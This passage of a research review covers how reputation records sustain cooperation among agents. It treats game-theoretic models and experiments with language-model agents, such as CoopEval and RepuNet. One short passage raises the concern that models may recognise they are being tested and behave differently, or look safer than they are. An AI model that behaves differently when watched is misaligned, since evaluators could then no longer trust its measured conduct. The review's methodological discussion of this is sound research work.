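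The same reasoning shows why this simple scheme needs g to be below 1. The scheme deters cheating only if an agent in bad standing loses cooperation in more than g further meetings, and it keeps marks from spreading only if that number is below one.

For g of 1 or more, Clark and colleagues found a stranger arrangement, which requires l > g + g². Within each group of rounds, agents begin by defecting on everyone until they have a certain number of marks. They then cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate. One mark short of the limit, they become what Clark and colleagues call "supercooperators", which cooperate with everyone, including partners that will defect on them. After one more mark, they defect permanently. Cheats can exploit supercooperators, but supercooperators collect marks more slowly because they have stopped punishing, so fewer agents end up in permanent bad standing.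 Clark and colleagues compare this to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities do better if people who break a norm get a chance to resume cooperating before facing harsher punishment. Trading agents seem unlikely to settle on this scheme unless someone designs it for them.

If g < l but neither g < 1 nor l > g + g² holds, universal defection is the only equilibrium. This result covers strict equilibria in which no two partners could both do better by switching together to another pair of actions that suits them both.

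Records that show both agents' actions in each meeting have none of these limits, as the previous section explained. The table compares the three kinds of record when agents stay a long time and records have few errors. The third row covers the two competing sellers from that section, who cooperate by keeping prices high.

| Payoffs | g | l | GrimK: highest share in good standing | Own actions, with dates | Both agents' actions |
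|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (running example) | 1 | 1 | 0 | No cooperation | Nearly full cooperation |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (Axelrod) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | No cooperation | Nearly full cooperation |
| 6, 5, 3, 0 (competing sellers) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | Nearly full cooperation | Nearly full cooperation |
| 8, 7, 5, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 71% | Nearly full cooperation | Nearly full cooperation |

### Judging a partner from a few past actions

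An agent may not have time to read a full record, or may be able to learn only a few things about its partner. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies very patient agents that see a small random sample of actions from a partner's whole history. Each agent decides whether to cooperate based on the number of defections in the sample. The population also includes a few committed agents, which follow a fixed rule, such as choosing at random, whether or not it benefits them.

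Heller and Mohlin show that when g is below l and the sample contains at least two actions, essentially only one pattern of behaviour supports full cooperation. All ordinary agents cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some defect and others cooperate.

The mixture is necessary because neither forgiving nor punishing a single defection would last if everyone did it. If everyone forgave one, an agent could defect in 1% of its meetings. A partner that saw two of its actions would find two defections only once in 10,000 cases, so the agent would gain from defecting with almost no risk of punishment. If everyone punished one, defections would multiply. With samples of two, each defection appears in two later samples on average, so it would provoke two more defections, each of which would provoke another two.

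Under Heller and Mohlin's formula, one in eight agents must be strict when the payoffs are 8, 7, 5 and 0, samples have a size of two, and committed agents defect half the time. Each defection appears in two partners' samples on average. Each of those partners has a one in eight chance of being strict and refusing to cooperate, in which case the defector loses 1 + l = 3.5. The expected later loss is therefore 2 × 1/8 × 3.5 = 0.875. The immediate gain depends on how likely the current partner is to defect, because defecting gains 2.5 against a defector and 0.5 against a cooperator.

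| Defections in the sample | Chance that the partner defects now | Gain from defecting | Later loss | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 19% | 0.875 | 0.875 | Either |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.875 | Defect |

The share of strict agents corrects itself. If it fell below one in eight, agents would lose less later by defecting, so strict agents, which defect after seeing one defection, would earn more than lenient ones and become more common.

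This rule works for any g below l, including values of 1 or more, where GrimK fails. The result depends partly on assuming that agents live forever and care equally about all future rounds. If the sample contains only one action, cooperation also requires g to be at most 1.

In the running example, g equals l, so the gain from defecting is the same in every row of the table. Agents can still cooperate in this way, but Heller and Mohlin find that only universal defection is then stable against small groups that behave differently. When g exceeds l, universal defection is the only equilibrium under mild assumptions about the committed agents.

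The committed agents also undermine some of the schemes in the previous section. Under contagion, a single agent that always defects makes everyone in a large group expect a breakdown, even after a long run of good meetings. Takahashi's scheme for games with g above l relies on agents being exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once a few agents behave differently from the rest, a partner's past becomes evidence of what it will do next, and agents are no longer indifferent. This is a serious objection to both schemes, because a real market of software agents will almost certainly contain some that are faulty or badly designed.

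Showing agents both sides of each sampled meeting, rather than only the partner's actions, can make cooperation harder. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation then requires g < (l + 1)/2, where g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. A game with g = 3 and l = 4 does not meet this condition, although it would support cooperation if agents saw only the partner's actions. In such a game, defection is deterred only if more than half of the later partners who see it refuse to cooperate. Most defections on cooperators then come from ordinary agents that had seen earlier bad conduct by the cooperator, so such a defection is weak evidence that the agent will defect again. Heller and Mohlin's best design shows a partner's actions only from meetings in which the other agent cooperated. It supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, because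 later partners never see that an agent defected on a defector.

This seems to conflict with Clark and colleagues' result that records of both actions always suffice, but the agents use the records differently. Clark and colleagues' agents see the whole record and can work out a partner's standing from it, while Heller and Mohlin's agents see a few meetings in isolation.

### Counts and rates

A fixed threshold treats three recorded defections in 50 meetings the same as three in 500. If punishment starts at three recorded defections (K = 3) and 2% of meetings produce a false mark, an agent that always cooperates has a 92% chance of being in good standing after 50 meetings, 24% after 200, and 0.3% after 500. Under any fixed K, an honest agent that keeps trading will eventually be punished.

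Agents could instead refuse a partner if 6% or more of its entries are defections. After 50 meetings this is the same as K = 3. After 200, an honest agent has about a 99.9% chance of being below the limit.

A 6% limit on the defection rate is too strict for new agents and too lenient for those with long records. One recorded defection in the first 16 meetings puts a newcomer over the limit, and about 28% of honest newcomers would get one. An agent with 200 clean entries could defect 12 times in a row without being refused, and would have a strong incentive to if it planned to leave soon.

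When agents see samples of different sizes, Heller and Mohlin find an equilibrium in which agents forgive one defection in a large sample but refuse to cooperate after one in a small sample. At a single size in between, the response is mixed. Agents presumably treat the samples differently because one defection among many cooperative acts is weaker evidence about the partner. Two defections lead to refusal whatever the sample size, so the rule depends on the number of defections as well as their rate.

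Basing punishment on a partner's rate of defection instead of the number of defections would not raise GrimK's upper limit of l/(1 + l). Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove in *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that this limit applies to every rule of this type in which bad standing is permanent, however agents derive that standing from a partner's own actions.

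Agents can also count only the defections among a partner's most recent entries, so that old ones eventually stop counting. If agents refuse a partner with three or more defections in its last 50 meetings, an honest agent has a 92% chance of being in good standing at any given later time. An established agent can cheat at most twice in any 50 meetings without being refused.

### Permanent and temporary punishment

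Permanent punishment becomes harmful when agents stay a long time. Suppose agents stay 50 rounds on average and use records that excuse justified defection, and each agent in good standing has a 2% chance per round of receiving a false mark. If one mark puts an agent in bad standing permanently, about half of all agents will be in bad standing at any time, even though none of them has cheated.

Clark and colleagues' journal version describes a temporary punishment for records that show both agents' actions. An agent that defects on a cooperator enters bad standing. It and its partners then defect on each other, and after M rounds of mutual defection it returns to good standing. If nearly everyone else is in good standing, the punishment deters cheating when

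δ + δ² + … + δ^M > g.

In the running example, a cheat loses 0.8 from one round of punishment, less than the 1 it gained. Two rounds bring the loss to 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, so M = 2 is enough. With the longer-lived agents above, M = 2 also deters cheating, and false marks keep only about 4% of agents in bad standing at any time. A longer punishment would increase the loss from every error without adding any deterrence these agents need. If g were 3, deterring agents with a δ of 0.8 would take seven rounds.

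Under the leading eight rules, one round of punishment is enough because the cheat has to cooperate while its partner defects. In the running example, this lowers the cheat's payoff by 1.6, slightly more than two rounds of mutual defection would. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) attributes the success of stern judging, one of the eight rules, partly to this combination of strict punishment and quick forgiveness.

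Forgiveness is harder to arrange with first-order records. Clark and colleagues found that letting each act of cooperation improve an agent's count under GrimK does not raise the maximum level of cooperation. With these records, the loss an agent suffers from a mark must still lie between g and l. Splitting the rounds into groups keeps the loss in that range by shortening the punishment, which averages 0.8 rounds in the example with 40 groups. With records that excuse justified defection, only the lower limit applies, so a designer can start with the shortest punishment that deters cheating.

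## What language-model agents do with accurate records

The theory so far assumes that agents always find the action that benefits them most. A language-model agent receives its partner's record as text in a prompt. Unless its designer has given it a rule, it must interpret the record and choose how to respond, so researchers need an experiment to learn whether it treats partners with good records better than those with bad ones.

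In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play the donation game with one another. According to Tewolde and colleagues, each model played only copies of itself, and the records went back only one round. Agents in a real market would run on different models and have longer histories. CoopEval (Tewolde et al., ICML 2026) mixed six models and showed them the past three rounds.

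### The design of CoopEval

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the smaller Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma of the running example.
- A public goods game, in which three agents each keep 1 point or put it into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally.
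- A trust game, in which one agent decides whether to invest more with another, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
- The traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, but the cheaper seller gains 2 more and the dearer one loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other.

Tewolde and colleagues ran each game once, then repeatedly with a fixed partner, and then repeatedly with a new random partner every round. Agents with changing partners saw one of two records. The first-order record covered the partner's last three rounds. The higher-order record also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done, what their partners had done, and so on. The researchers ran every repeated game for 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance that a game with δ = 0.8 would have reached it, which makes the results less noisy.

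They also tested two arrangements that need no history. In mediation, an agent can hand its choice to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does, so an agent that defects on a delegating partner gets 1, when it would have got 2 by delegating too. In contracting, agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose any agent that cooperates collects 2 points from its partner. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 2. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating then earns more whatever the partner does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

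### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can support cooperation, but the guarantee is weaker for the records they tested. If a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every agent prefers, such as mutual cooperation, agents with mediation or contracts can reach the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point, even after someone has cheated, so the agents would carry out their threats. The same is true for fixed partners and for higher-order records if δ is high enough and the history goes back to the first round.

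The proof for records uses a harsh form of the standing rule, in which bad standing is permanent. Applying this rule requires the whole chain of earlier partners' histories. For first-order records, and for any record that stops after k rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that there is a Nash equilibrium with cooperation. In that equilibrium, cooperating is each agent's best plan as long as the others threaten to punish defection, but the others might not want to carry out the threat. The experiments used k = 3, so only this weaker result applies to them.

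In the prisoner's dilemma, though, three rounds of history are enough to make the threat of punishment credible. Tewolde and colleagues' prompt for higher-order records lists both agents' actions in each past meeting, and the first-order version appears to do the same. If so, the first-order record contains more than the partner's own actions, and is closer to the records that Clark and colleagues found sufficient in every prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents cooperate unless either of them has defected on a cooperator in its last three meetings, in which case both defect. An agent that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each of the next three rounds, an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 if nearly everyone else is in good standing. Agents are also willing to punish, since defecting on a defector does not count against them. The models therefore had enough information, and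 enough to lose in later rounds, to cooperate nearly all the time.

### How much the models cooperated

The agents did not come close to full cooperation. The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues report the overall averages, and the single-game columns apply the same scale to their results.

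| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fixed partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| New partners, first-order records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| New partners, higher-order records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
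| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the score equals the share of choices that were cooperative, because cooperating takes 1 point from the agent who does it and gives the other agent 2. So the models cooperated about 41% of the time with first-order records, compared with 77% when they kept the same partner.

Records clearly raised cooperation, since without any mechanism the models cooperated only 10% of the time. But they raised it little in the traveler's dilemma, and in every game they raised it less than a fixed partner did. People may differ from models here. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people gave more under indirect than direct reciprocity, although it tested whether people who had received help passed it on, not whether they rewarded partners for their records.

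The models seem to have been able to read the records, but they have trouble cooperating when an agent could gain by cheating a partner that cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which an agent does best by cooperating as long as its partner does too. The average payoff in that game rose from 3.67 without any mechanism to 4.96 with first-order records, out of a possible 5, slightly better than with a fixed partner.

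In a further simulation, users kept switching to the models that earned the most. The average score rose to 0.99 with fixed partners and to 1.00 with mediation and contracts, so competition favoured models that could sustain cooperation under these arrangements. The method needs separate payoffs for each combination of models, which games with changing partners do not provide, so it could not test whether competition would also improve how models use records.

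Mediation and contracts work much better than records, but they require someone to enforce the payments or hold agents to the mediator's choice. A record only has to be readable, and each agent then decides how to respond to it.

### How the models responded to a partner's last action

Tewolde and colleagues also looked at what models did after seeing how their partner had acted in the previous round. When the partner had defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time, which is roughly what indirect reciprocity requires. Surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated than with partners that had no history.

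Taken at face value, this means a good record was worth less than an empty one. An agent would then have little reason to build a good record, and it would have a reason to discard its record and start again under a new name if it could.

The comparison is confounded, however, because agents have no history only in the first round, when nobody has seen a defection. In later rounds, a partner that cooperated in the previous round may have defected in the two rounds before, and the agent may have just been cheated by someone else. Models that became warier over time would produce the same figures. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to add newcomers with empty records to a game already under way.

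The models' stated reasons suggest that wariness is at least part of the explanation. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the written reasoning behind each decision into 15 categories. With records, 58% of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about what the other agents intended, a higher share than under any other mechanism. Reciprocity (rewarding cooperation or punishing defection) came up occasionally with fixed partners but not with records. The models may therefore have treated a record as weak evidence of what the partner would do next, and they do not seem to have treated it as grounds for reward or punishment.

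Cooperation can break down quickly among agents that respond this way. If they defect on nine in ten partners that defected last time, every ten defections lead to nine more, which their next partners see and respond to in the same way. Defections on partners with good records add to the total, and nothing in this pattern restores cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners keep changing, a few uncooperative agents may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone.

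In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions took the uncooperative action 50% to 100% of the time. This may be why Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest average payoff of the six models with fixed partners and the lowest with both kinds of record. If an agent starts by cooperating, a fixed partner can cooperate in return, but new partners can exploit it one after another.

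### Shorter records, lower δ and the depth of the record

Tewolde and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with different values of k and δ. The table converts their average payoffs into rates of cooperation.

| Rounds shown (k) | δ | First-order records | Higher-order records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 41% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 32% | 41% |
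| 4 | 0.8 | 42% | 41% |

Agents reportedly cooperated more when histories were shorter and when δ was lower. The δ result is more surprising, because a lower δ means that agents expect fewer future rounds and so have less to lose by cheating.

The scoring method could account for much of it. A lower δ gives the first rounds more weight, so if cooperation starts high and then declines, a lower δ raises the score even when agents behave the same way. Suppose agents cooperate 80% of the time in the first two rounds and 20% afterwards. Those two rounds carry 51% of the weight when δ is 0.7, 36% when it is 0.8 and 19% when it is 0.9. The scores would then be 51%, 42% and 31%, very close to the first-order column. It is uncertain whether cooperation fell like this, but such a fall would fit with the models being most cooperative towards partners without a history. The scoring method would also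 explain why δ made little difference with fixed partners, if cooperation there stayed steady from round to round.

Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the length of the history matters because models handle long histories poorly. Another possibility follows from Heller and Mohlin's argument about samples. A defection stays visible to the next k partners, so if all of them punish it, one defection leads to three more when k = 3 but only two when k = 2. Models that punish nearly every defection they see would then do better with a shorter history. But neither explanation accounts for the result at k = 4, which is no lower than at k = 3.

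The evidence that higher-order records do harm is weaker than it looks from the overall averages. About two thirds of the gap between 0.32 and 0.23 comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, higher-order records did better in two of the five settings and worse in the other three, and both kinds of record averaged 44% across all five. It seems safer to conclude that the models gained nothing from the extra information. That is still a poor result, because an agent needs this information to recognise justified defection.

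Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination in these comparisons only three times, and they warn that results for single combinations may not be statistically significant. The payoffs of individual models varied widely between similar settings. With higher-order records and δ at 0.8, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.89 points at k = 2, 1.09 at k = 3 and 1.80 at k = 4, a pattern that record length can't plausibly explain. The large differences between mechanisms are more trustworthy because they draw on more than 50,000 decisions in all.

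### RepuNet

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, report a much better result. ("MASs" are multi-agent systems.) Their system, RepuNet, does not hand agents a list of past actions. After each meeting, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also writes one for itself. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future rounds, and whether to gossip about it to another agent. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's own reputation, and updates its opinion. (False gossip is a subject for a later section.)

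The researchers ran 20 GPT-4o mini agents in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the second, residents decided whether to join a voluntary programme to save electricity. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, which could keep to the agreed split or break it. The table shows the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds of five runs, for the full system and for versions with parts removed.

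| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The result also appears with models other than GPT-4o mini. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ren and colleagues report 95% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with RepuNet for both Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10% and 25%, respectively, without it.

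These agents may have done so much better than the ones in CoopEval partly because their prompts gave them different goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and cooperative and the other ten as self-interested, while CoopEval told every agent to maximize its own points. But the descriptions cannot be the whole explanation, since the same mix of agents cooperated only 9% of the time without RepuNet.

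The prompts also listed trustworthiness, pro-sociality and competence as the traits agents should assess in one another, so all the agents started with similar ideas of a good reputation. In CoopEval, by contrast, each model had to guess how other models would interpret its record. An agent that is unsure whether others will reward cooperation has less reason to cooperate.

RepuNet agents could also drop a partner, whereas CoopEval's agents had to play whomever they drew. Clark and colleagues showed that the option to drop a partner lets first-order records support cooperation where they otherwise could not. Ren and colleagues found that cooperative agents formed dense clusters and left the defectors isolated.

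The timing of the measurement also helped. Ren and colleagues averaged the last five rounds, after agents had time to sort themselves into groups, while CoopEval gives a fifth of the total weight to the first round alone.

In the version of RepuNet without gossip, agents judged partners only from their own meetings and shared no records, yet cooperation fell by only two to four percentage points. Most of RepuNet's success therefore seems to come from direct reciprocity and the choice of partners, which can do much to sustain cooperation among 20 agents that are free to keep meeting the same contacts. RepuNet is good evidence that asking agents to form and update opinions of one another helps, but it is much weaker evidence about a market of strangers.

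The gossip also differed from human gossip in that about 90% of it was positive in the electricity scenario, where the researchers analysed it. Praise can help agents find good partners, but a system that relies on gossip to warn about cheats needs agents that report bad conduct.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies indirect reciprocity alone, using a donation game in which self-interested language-model agents share public gossip. No pair meets more than once, because repeat meetings would also allow direct reciprocity.

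### How models judge justified defection

RepuNet's prompts include a question about whether an agent tends to help others, but no guidance on how to judge an agent that refuses to help a cheat.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge donors in a donation game. The models disagreed about donors that refused to help recipients with a bad reputation. Their judgements mixed image scoring, which condemns such refusals, with simple standing, which excuses them. The researchers combined such judgements with a population model in which some agents always help, some never help and some help only those with a good reputation.

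A mixture of the two rules can stop agents from punishing cheats. Suppose again that C, with a clean record, meets the cheat A in the running example, with four more rounds to come. If C cooperates, it can expect 8 points. If it defects, it gets 1 point now, then 2 from each later partner that excuses the defection and 1 from each that does not. If a share x of those partners do not excuse it, C can expect a total of 9 − 4x, so it gains by punishing A only if x is below one quarter. If more than a quarter of the agents in a market run on models that count every refusal as bad, even agents that excuse justified defection score higher by cooperating with cheats.

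Language models can also be too forgiving. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends the theory to games with more than two players. It finds 128 combinations of rules for judging and acting that stably sustain cooperation in a three-player public goods game, all of which follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". The paper also tested language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges of reputation in such games. It describes them as "overly forgiving" and finds that they can be unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run.

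CoopEval's models defected on nearly every partner that had just defected, but this is not good evidence that models hold strict standards, especially since they also often defected on partners that had just cooperated. An agent that plays the game earns more in the current round by defecting, whatever it thinks of its partner. A judge has nothing at stake, so the high rates of defection are consistent with the finding that models forgive too much when judging.

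The three-player theory may also help explain the low scores in CoopEval's public goods game. If 80% of agents have good records, an agent finds two good partners in only 64% of its meetings, so cooperation stops more often than it would between pairs. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* adds that in some of these systems, cooperation survives only if enough agents start with good reputations. Models that defect in the first round could push a group below that threshold before the records have any effect.

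### What can small games show about deployed agents?

Some researchers who work on cooperation between AI agents doubt that more experiments of this kind are useful. The games are far simpler than real transactions. Language models are sensitive to wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs, and their training data is full of discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Models that are poor at pursuing goals may cooperate because they fail to notice a chance to cheat, which would make them look safer than they are. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

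CoopEval supports some of these worries. Tewolde and colleagues avoided naming the game and labelled the actions "A0" and "A1", but in one response printed in the paper, Gemini 3 Flash still identifies it as a classic prisoner's dilemma before working out what to do. The models also did best in the prisoner's dilemma overall, which Tewolde and colleagues suspect may be because the game is simple or common in the training data. A score of 0.41 in this game may therefore be higher than the same models would reach in a less familiar one.

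Incompetence is a less serious worry here because the newer models defected in the one-round games, which shows that they saw the chance to cheat. When they cooperated under one of the mechanisms, their most common reasons were their own payoff and the strategies they expected from others.

Comparisons between conditions are also more robust than the scores themselves. The models, games and payoffs stayed the same when the mechanism changed, so a general tendency to be nice or to recognise a test cannot easily explain why cooperation fell from 0.59 with fixed partners to 0.32 with records. However, the prompts for the two conditions differed in length and layout, which could explain some of the gap.

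CoopEval's records were short, complete and true, and the models still made little use of them, so it would be risky to assume that similar agents will do better with the long and incomplete records of a real platform. However, the six models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. Designers can also write a rule such as standing into an agent's instructions, or have the platform compute and display a reputation, instead of leaving the agent to work out its own response. Tewolde and colleagues did not test this and name it as a question for future work.

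The critics propose studying the abilities and tendencies that cooperation depends on, one at a time and in many different tasks. For records, a researcher could test whether an agent can tell from a history which partners are trustworthy, whether it expects its own conduct to affect how others treat it, and whether it will give up something to punish a cheat. Researchers would then use games like CoopEval's to check predictions. For instance, if models fail mainly because they do not expect others to reward a good record, telling them to expect that reward should raise cooperation more than giving them a longer history.

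## Records with missing entries and observers who disagree

The agents in CoopEval could see everything their partners had done in the last three rounds. On a real platform, some entries never reach the record, perhaps because a buyer forgets to report a failed delivery or a server drops the message. These gaps are unintentional, but each one lets a defection go unpunished.

### Entries that go missing at random

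Suppose a record marks only unprovoked defections, and agents shun a marked partner for good. Each unprovoked defection reaches the record with probability q, the detection rate. If A cheats once, it gains g. With probability q it then loses 1 in every later round, and it can expect δ/(1 − δ) of those. Cooperation therefore pays if

qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

In the running example this becomes 4q ≥ 1. Agents still have reason to cooperate when three quarters of all defections leave no trace.

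An agent that gets away with cheating once can try again. The table gives the points an agent can expect if it cooperates throughout, cheats once, or defects in every round.

| Detection rate | Steady cooperation | Cheating once | Defecting in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| 25% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 7 | 7 |

When the detection rate is below 25%, a persistent cheat does better than an occasional one, but both strategies stop being worthwhile at the same rate. The lowest detection rate that deters cheating is g(1 − δ)/δ, which falls as agents stay longer. For agents that stay 50 rounds on average, a rate of about 2% is enough when g is 1.

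A platform can therefore discard some doubtful reports, even though it loses true entries along with the false ones. In the running example, it could lose up to three quarters of the true entries and still deter A from cheating. This calculation assumes that A cannot predict which defections will go unrecorded. If A knows that certain buyers never report, it can cheat them safely, however high the average detection rate is.

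Forgiving rules need the same detection rate even though their punishments are short. Under the leading eight rules, a cheat regains its good reputation by cooperating with a good partner that defects on it. If the platform fails to record this cooperation, the cheat's reputation stays bad and it has to cooperate again in the next round. Gaps in the record therefore make punishment less likely but longer. Together, these two effects give exactly the condition above in any donation game.

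Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, found that the two effects cancel completely when agents stay indefinitely, so the detection rate does not affect whether cooperation is stable. They warn that agents that leave sooner may not have time to restore a bad reputation, which is why the rate still matters when δ is 0.8.

Failed lookups do more damage than missing entries. Suppose every defection reaches the record, but a partner can read it only some of the time and cooperates when it cannot. A marked agent then keeps finding partners to exploit for as long as it stays. This is equivalent to a market where only some agents read records, so in the running example five eighths of lookups have to succeed, compared with a detection rate of one quarter when entries are missing. Longer stays help much less here. *Indirect Reciprocity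 under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) found that even when agents stay indefinitely, the success rate must exceed c/b, which is one half in the example. Kim and Murase confirm this result.

Full cooperation in this model also requires agents to treat a partner with an unknown reputation as a good one. Kim and Murase compare this to the presumption of innocence. They also show that fines can make up for failed lookups. If an agent can give up 0.5 points to take 4 from a partner it knows to be bad, only one lookup in six has to succeed in the example. The fines reduce overall payoffs by almost nothing, because agents seldom have to impose them. But if errors give many honest agents bad reputations, the same fines can leave everyone worse off than if they all defected.

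### Records that go back only a few rounds

A platform may also keep each entry for a limited time. A recorded defection then lowers the cheat's payoff by 1 in each round while partners can still see it. The table shows how this limit changes the running example.

| Rounds an entry stays visible | Expected loss from a recorded defection | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
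| 1 | 0.80 | None is high enough |
| 2 | 1.44 | 69% |
| 3 | 1.95 | 51% |
| 5 | 2.69 | 37% |
| 10 | 3.57 | 28% |
| No limit | 4.00 | 25% |

Missing entries do more harm when memory is short. A record that covers three rounds is long enough if it is complete, but not if it omits slightly more than half of the defections. Extra memory adds little beyond about ten rounds, because most agents will have left by then.

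Limited memory causes a different problem when one agent has to trust the other first, as when a buyer pays before the seller delivers. Suppose entries last three rounds, and buyers are supposed to refuse any seller whose record shows a failure. A seller whose only failure will disappear after the current round will have a clean record if it delivers now, but will face three rounds without trade if it cheats. It has as much reason to deliver as a seller with a clean record, so a buyer gains by trusting it. But if buyers trust such sellers, the ban lasts only two rounds, and the same argument applies to a seller in the second round of its ban. Repeating the argument eliminates the ban, so sellers no longer have any reason to deliver.

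The economists V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas analysed this problem in credit markets. They found that trust breaks down when lenders see exactly when recent defaults occurred, but can survive if the record shows only that a borrower defaulted at some point in the period. Lenders then cannot identify the borrowers whose ban is nearly over, and lending to anyone who defaulted in the period is risky because the most recent defaulters have little to lose by defaulting again. Dates are therefore harmful here, although they helped in the schemes of Clark and colleagues. The running example avoids the problem because both agents move at once, and an agent that expects its partner to defect does best by defecting too.

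### How one missed observation spreads

So far, all agents have read the same record, and a missing entry was missing for everyone. If each agent keeps its own record of what it sees, one agent can have an entry that another lacks. Suppose A cheats B, and C sees this but D does not. Both C and D use the standing rule, which excuses defection against a bad partner.

| Event | C's judgement | D's judgement |
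|---|---|---|
| A defects on B | A is bad | None, since D missed it |
| C defects on A | C was justified | C cheated a good agent and is bad |
| D defects on C | D cheated a good agent and is bad | D was justified |

C and D have both followed the rule correctly, but each now regards the other as a cheat. Any agent that watches them will agree with one or the other, depending on what it saw earlier, and its own later actions will look wrong to agents that disagree with it.

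How fast disagreement spreads depends on the rule observers use to judge actions. Under stern judging, observers condemn cooperating with a bad partner as well as defecting on a good one. This rule is especially vulnerable because an observer approves of an agent's action exactly when it agrees with the agent about the partner. Suppose each agent independently regards a random 2% of the others as bad. An agent and its observer then disagree about the partner in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of cases, so 3.9% of reputations are bad once every agent has acted and observers have updated their opinions. With further updates, the share rises to 7.5%, 14%, 24%, 36% and 46%, and it settles at 50%, where reputations are no more informative than coin tosses.

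The standing rule is more robust, because an agent that cooperates always looks good. An observer condemns an action only if the agent thought its partner was bad and the observer thought the partner was good. With the same starting point, that happens in 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96% of cases, so old disagreements fade slowly, although new errors keep creating more. But the leniency that protects honest agents from one another also makes the rule easier for cheats to satisfy.

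### The leading eight under private information

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight rules under these conditions. In their simulations, 50 agents played a donation game in which helping lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Agents other than the two involved saw each action with probability 90%, and everyone who learned of an action misread it with probability 5%. Each agent kept its own opinions of the others. In each simulation, agents could follow the one rule being tested, always cooperate or always defect, and over time they copied the strategies of others that earned more. The table shows how often agents used each rule in the long run.

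| Rule | Share of the time in use |
|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% |
| Judging | 50.0%, but without any cooperation |
| First rule (no common name) | 30.0% |
| Staying | 24.4% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% |
| Fifth rule (no common name) | 0.5% |
| Fourth rule (no common name) | 0.1% |
| Stern judging | 0.0% |

All eight rules are stable when reputations are public, but only one of them did well here. Four of the seven that failed, including simple standing and stern judging, did so because they approve when a bad agent defects on another bad agent. When there are many cheats, they often meet each other, and each meeting can give one of them a good reputation. When a third of the agents always defected, agents using these four rules regarded between 31% and 50% of those defectors as good.

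Judging fails in the opposite way, because it is so strict that under noise its users come to see everyone as bad, including one another, and always defect. The first rule and staying support some cooperation, but agents that always cooperate can displace them, and defectors then exploit those cooperators.

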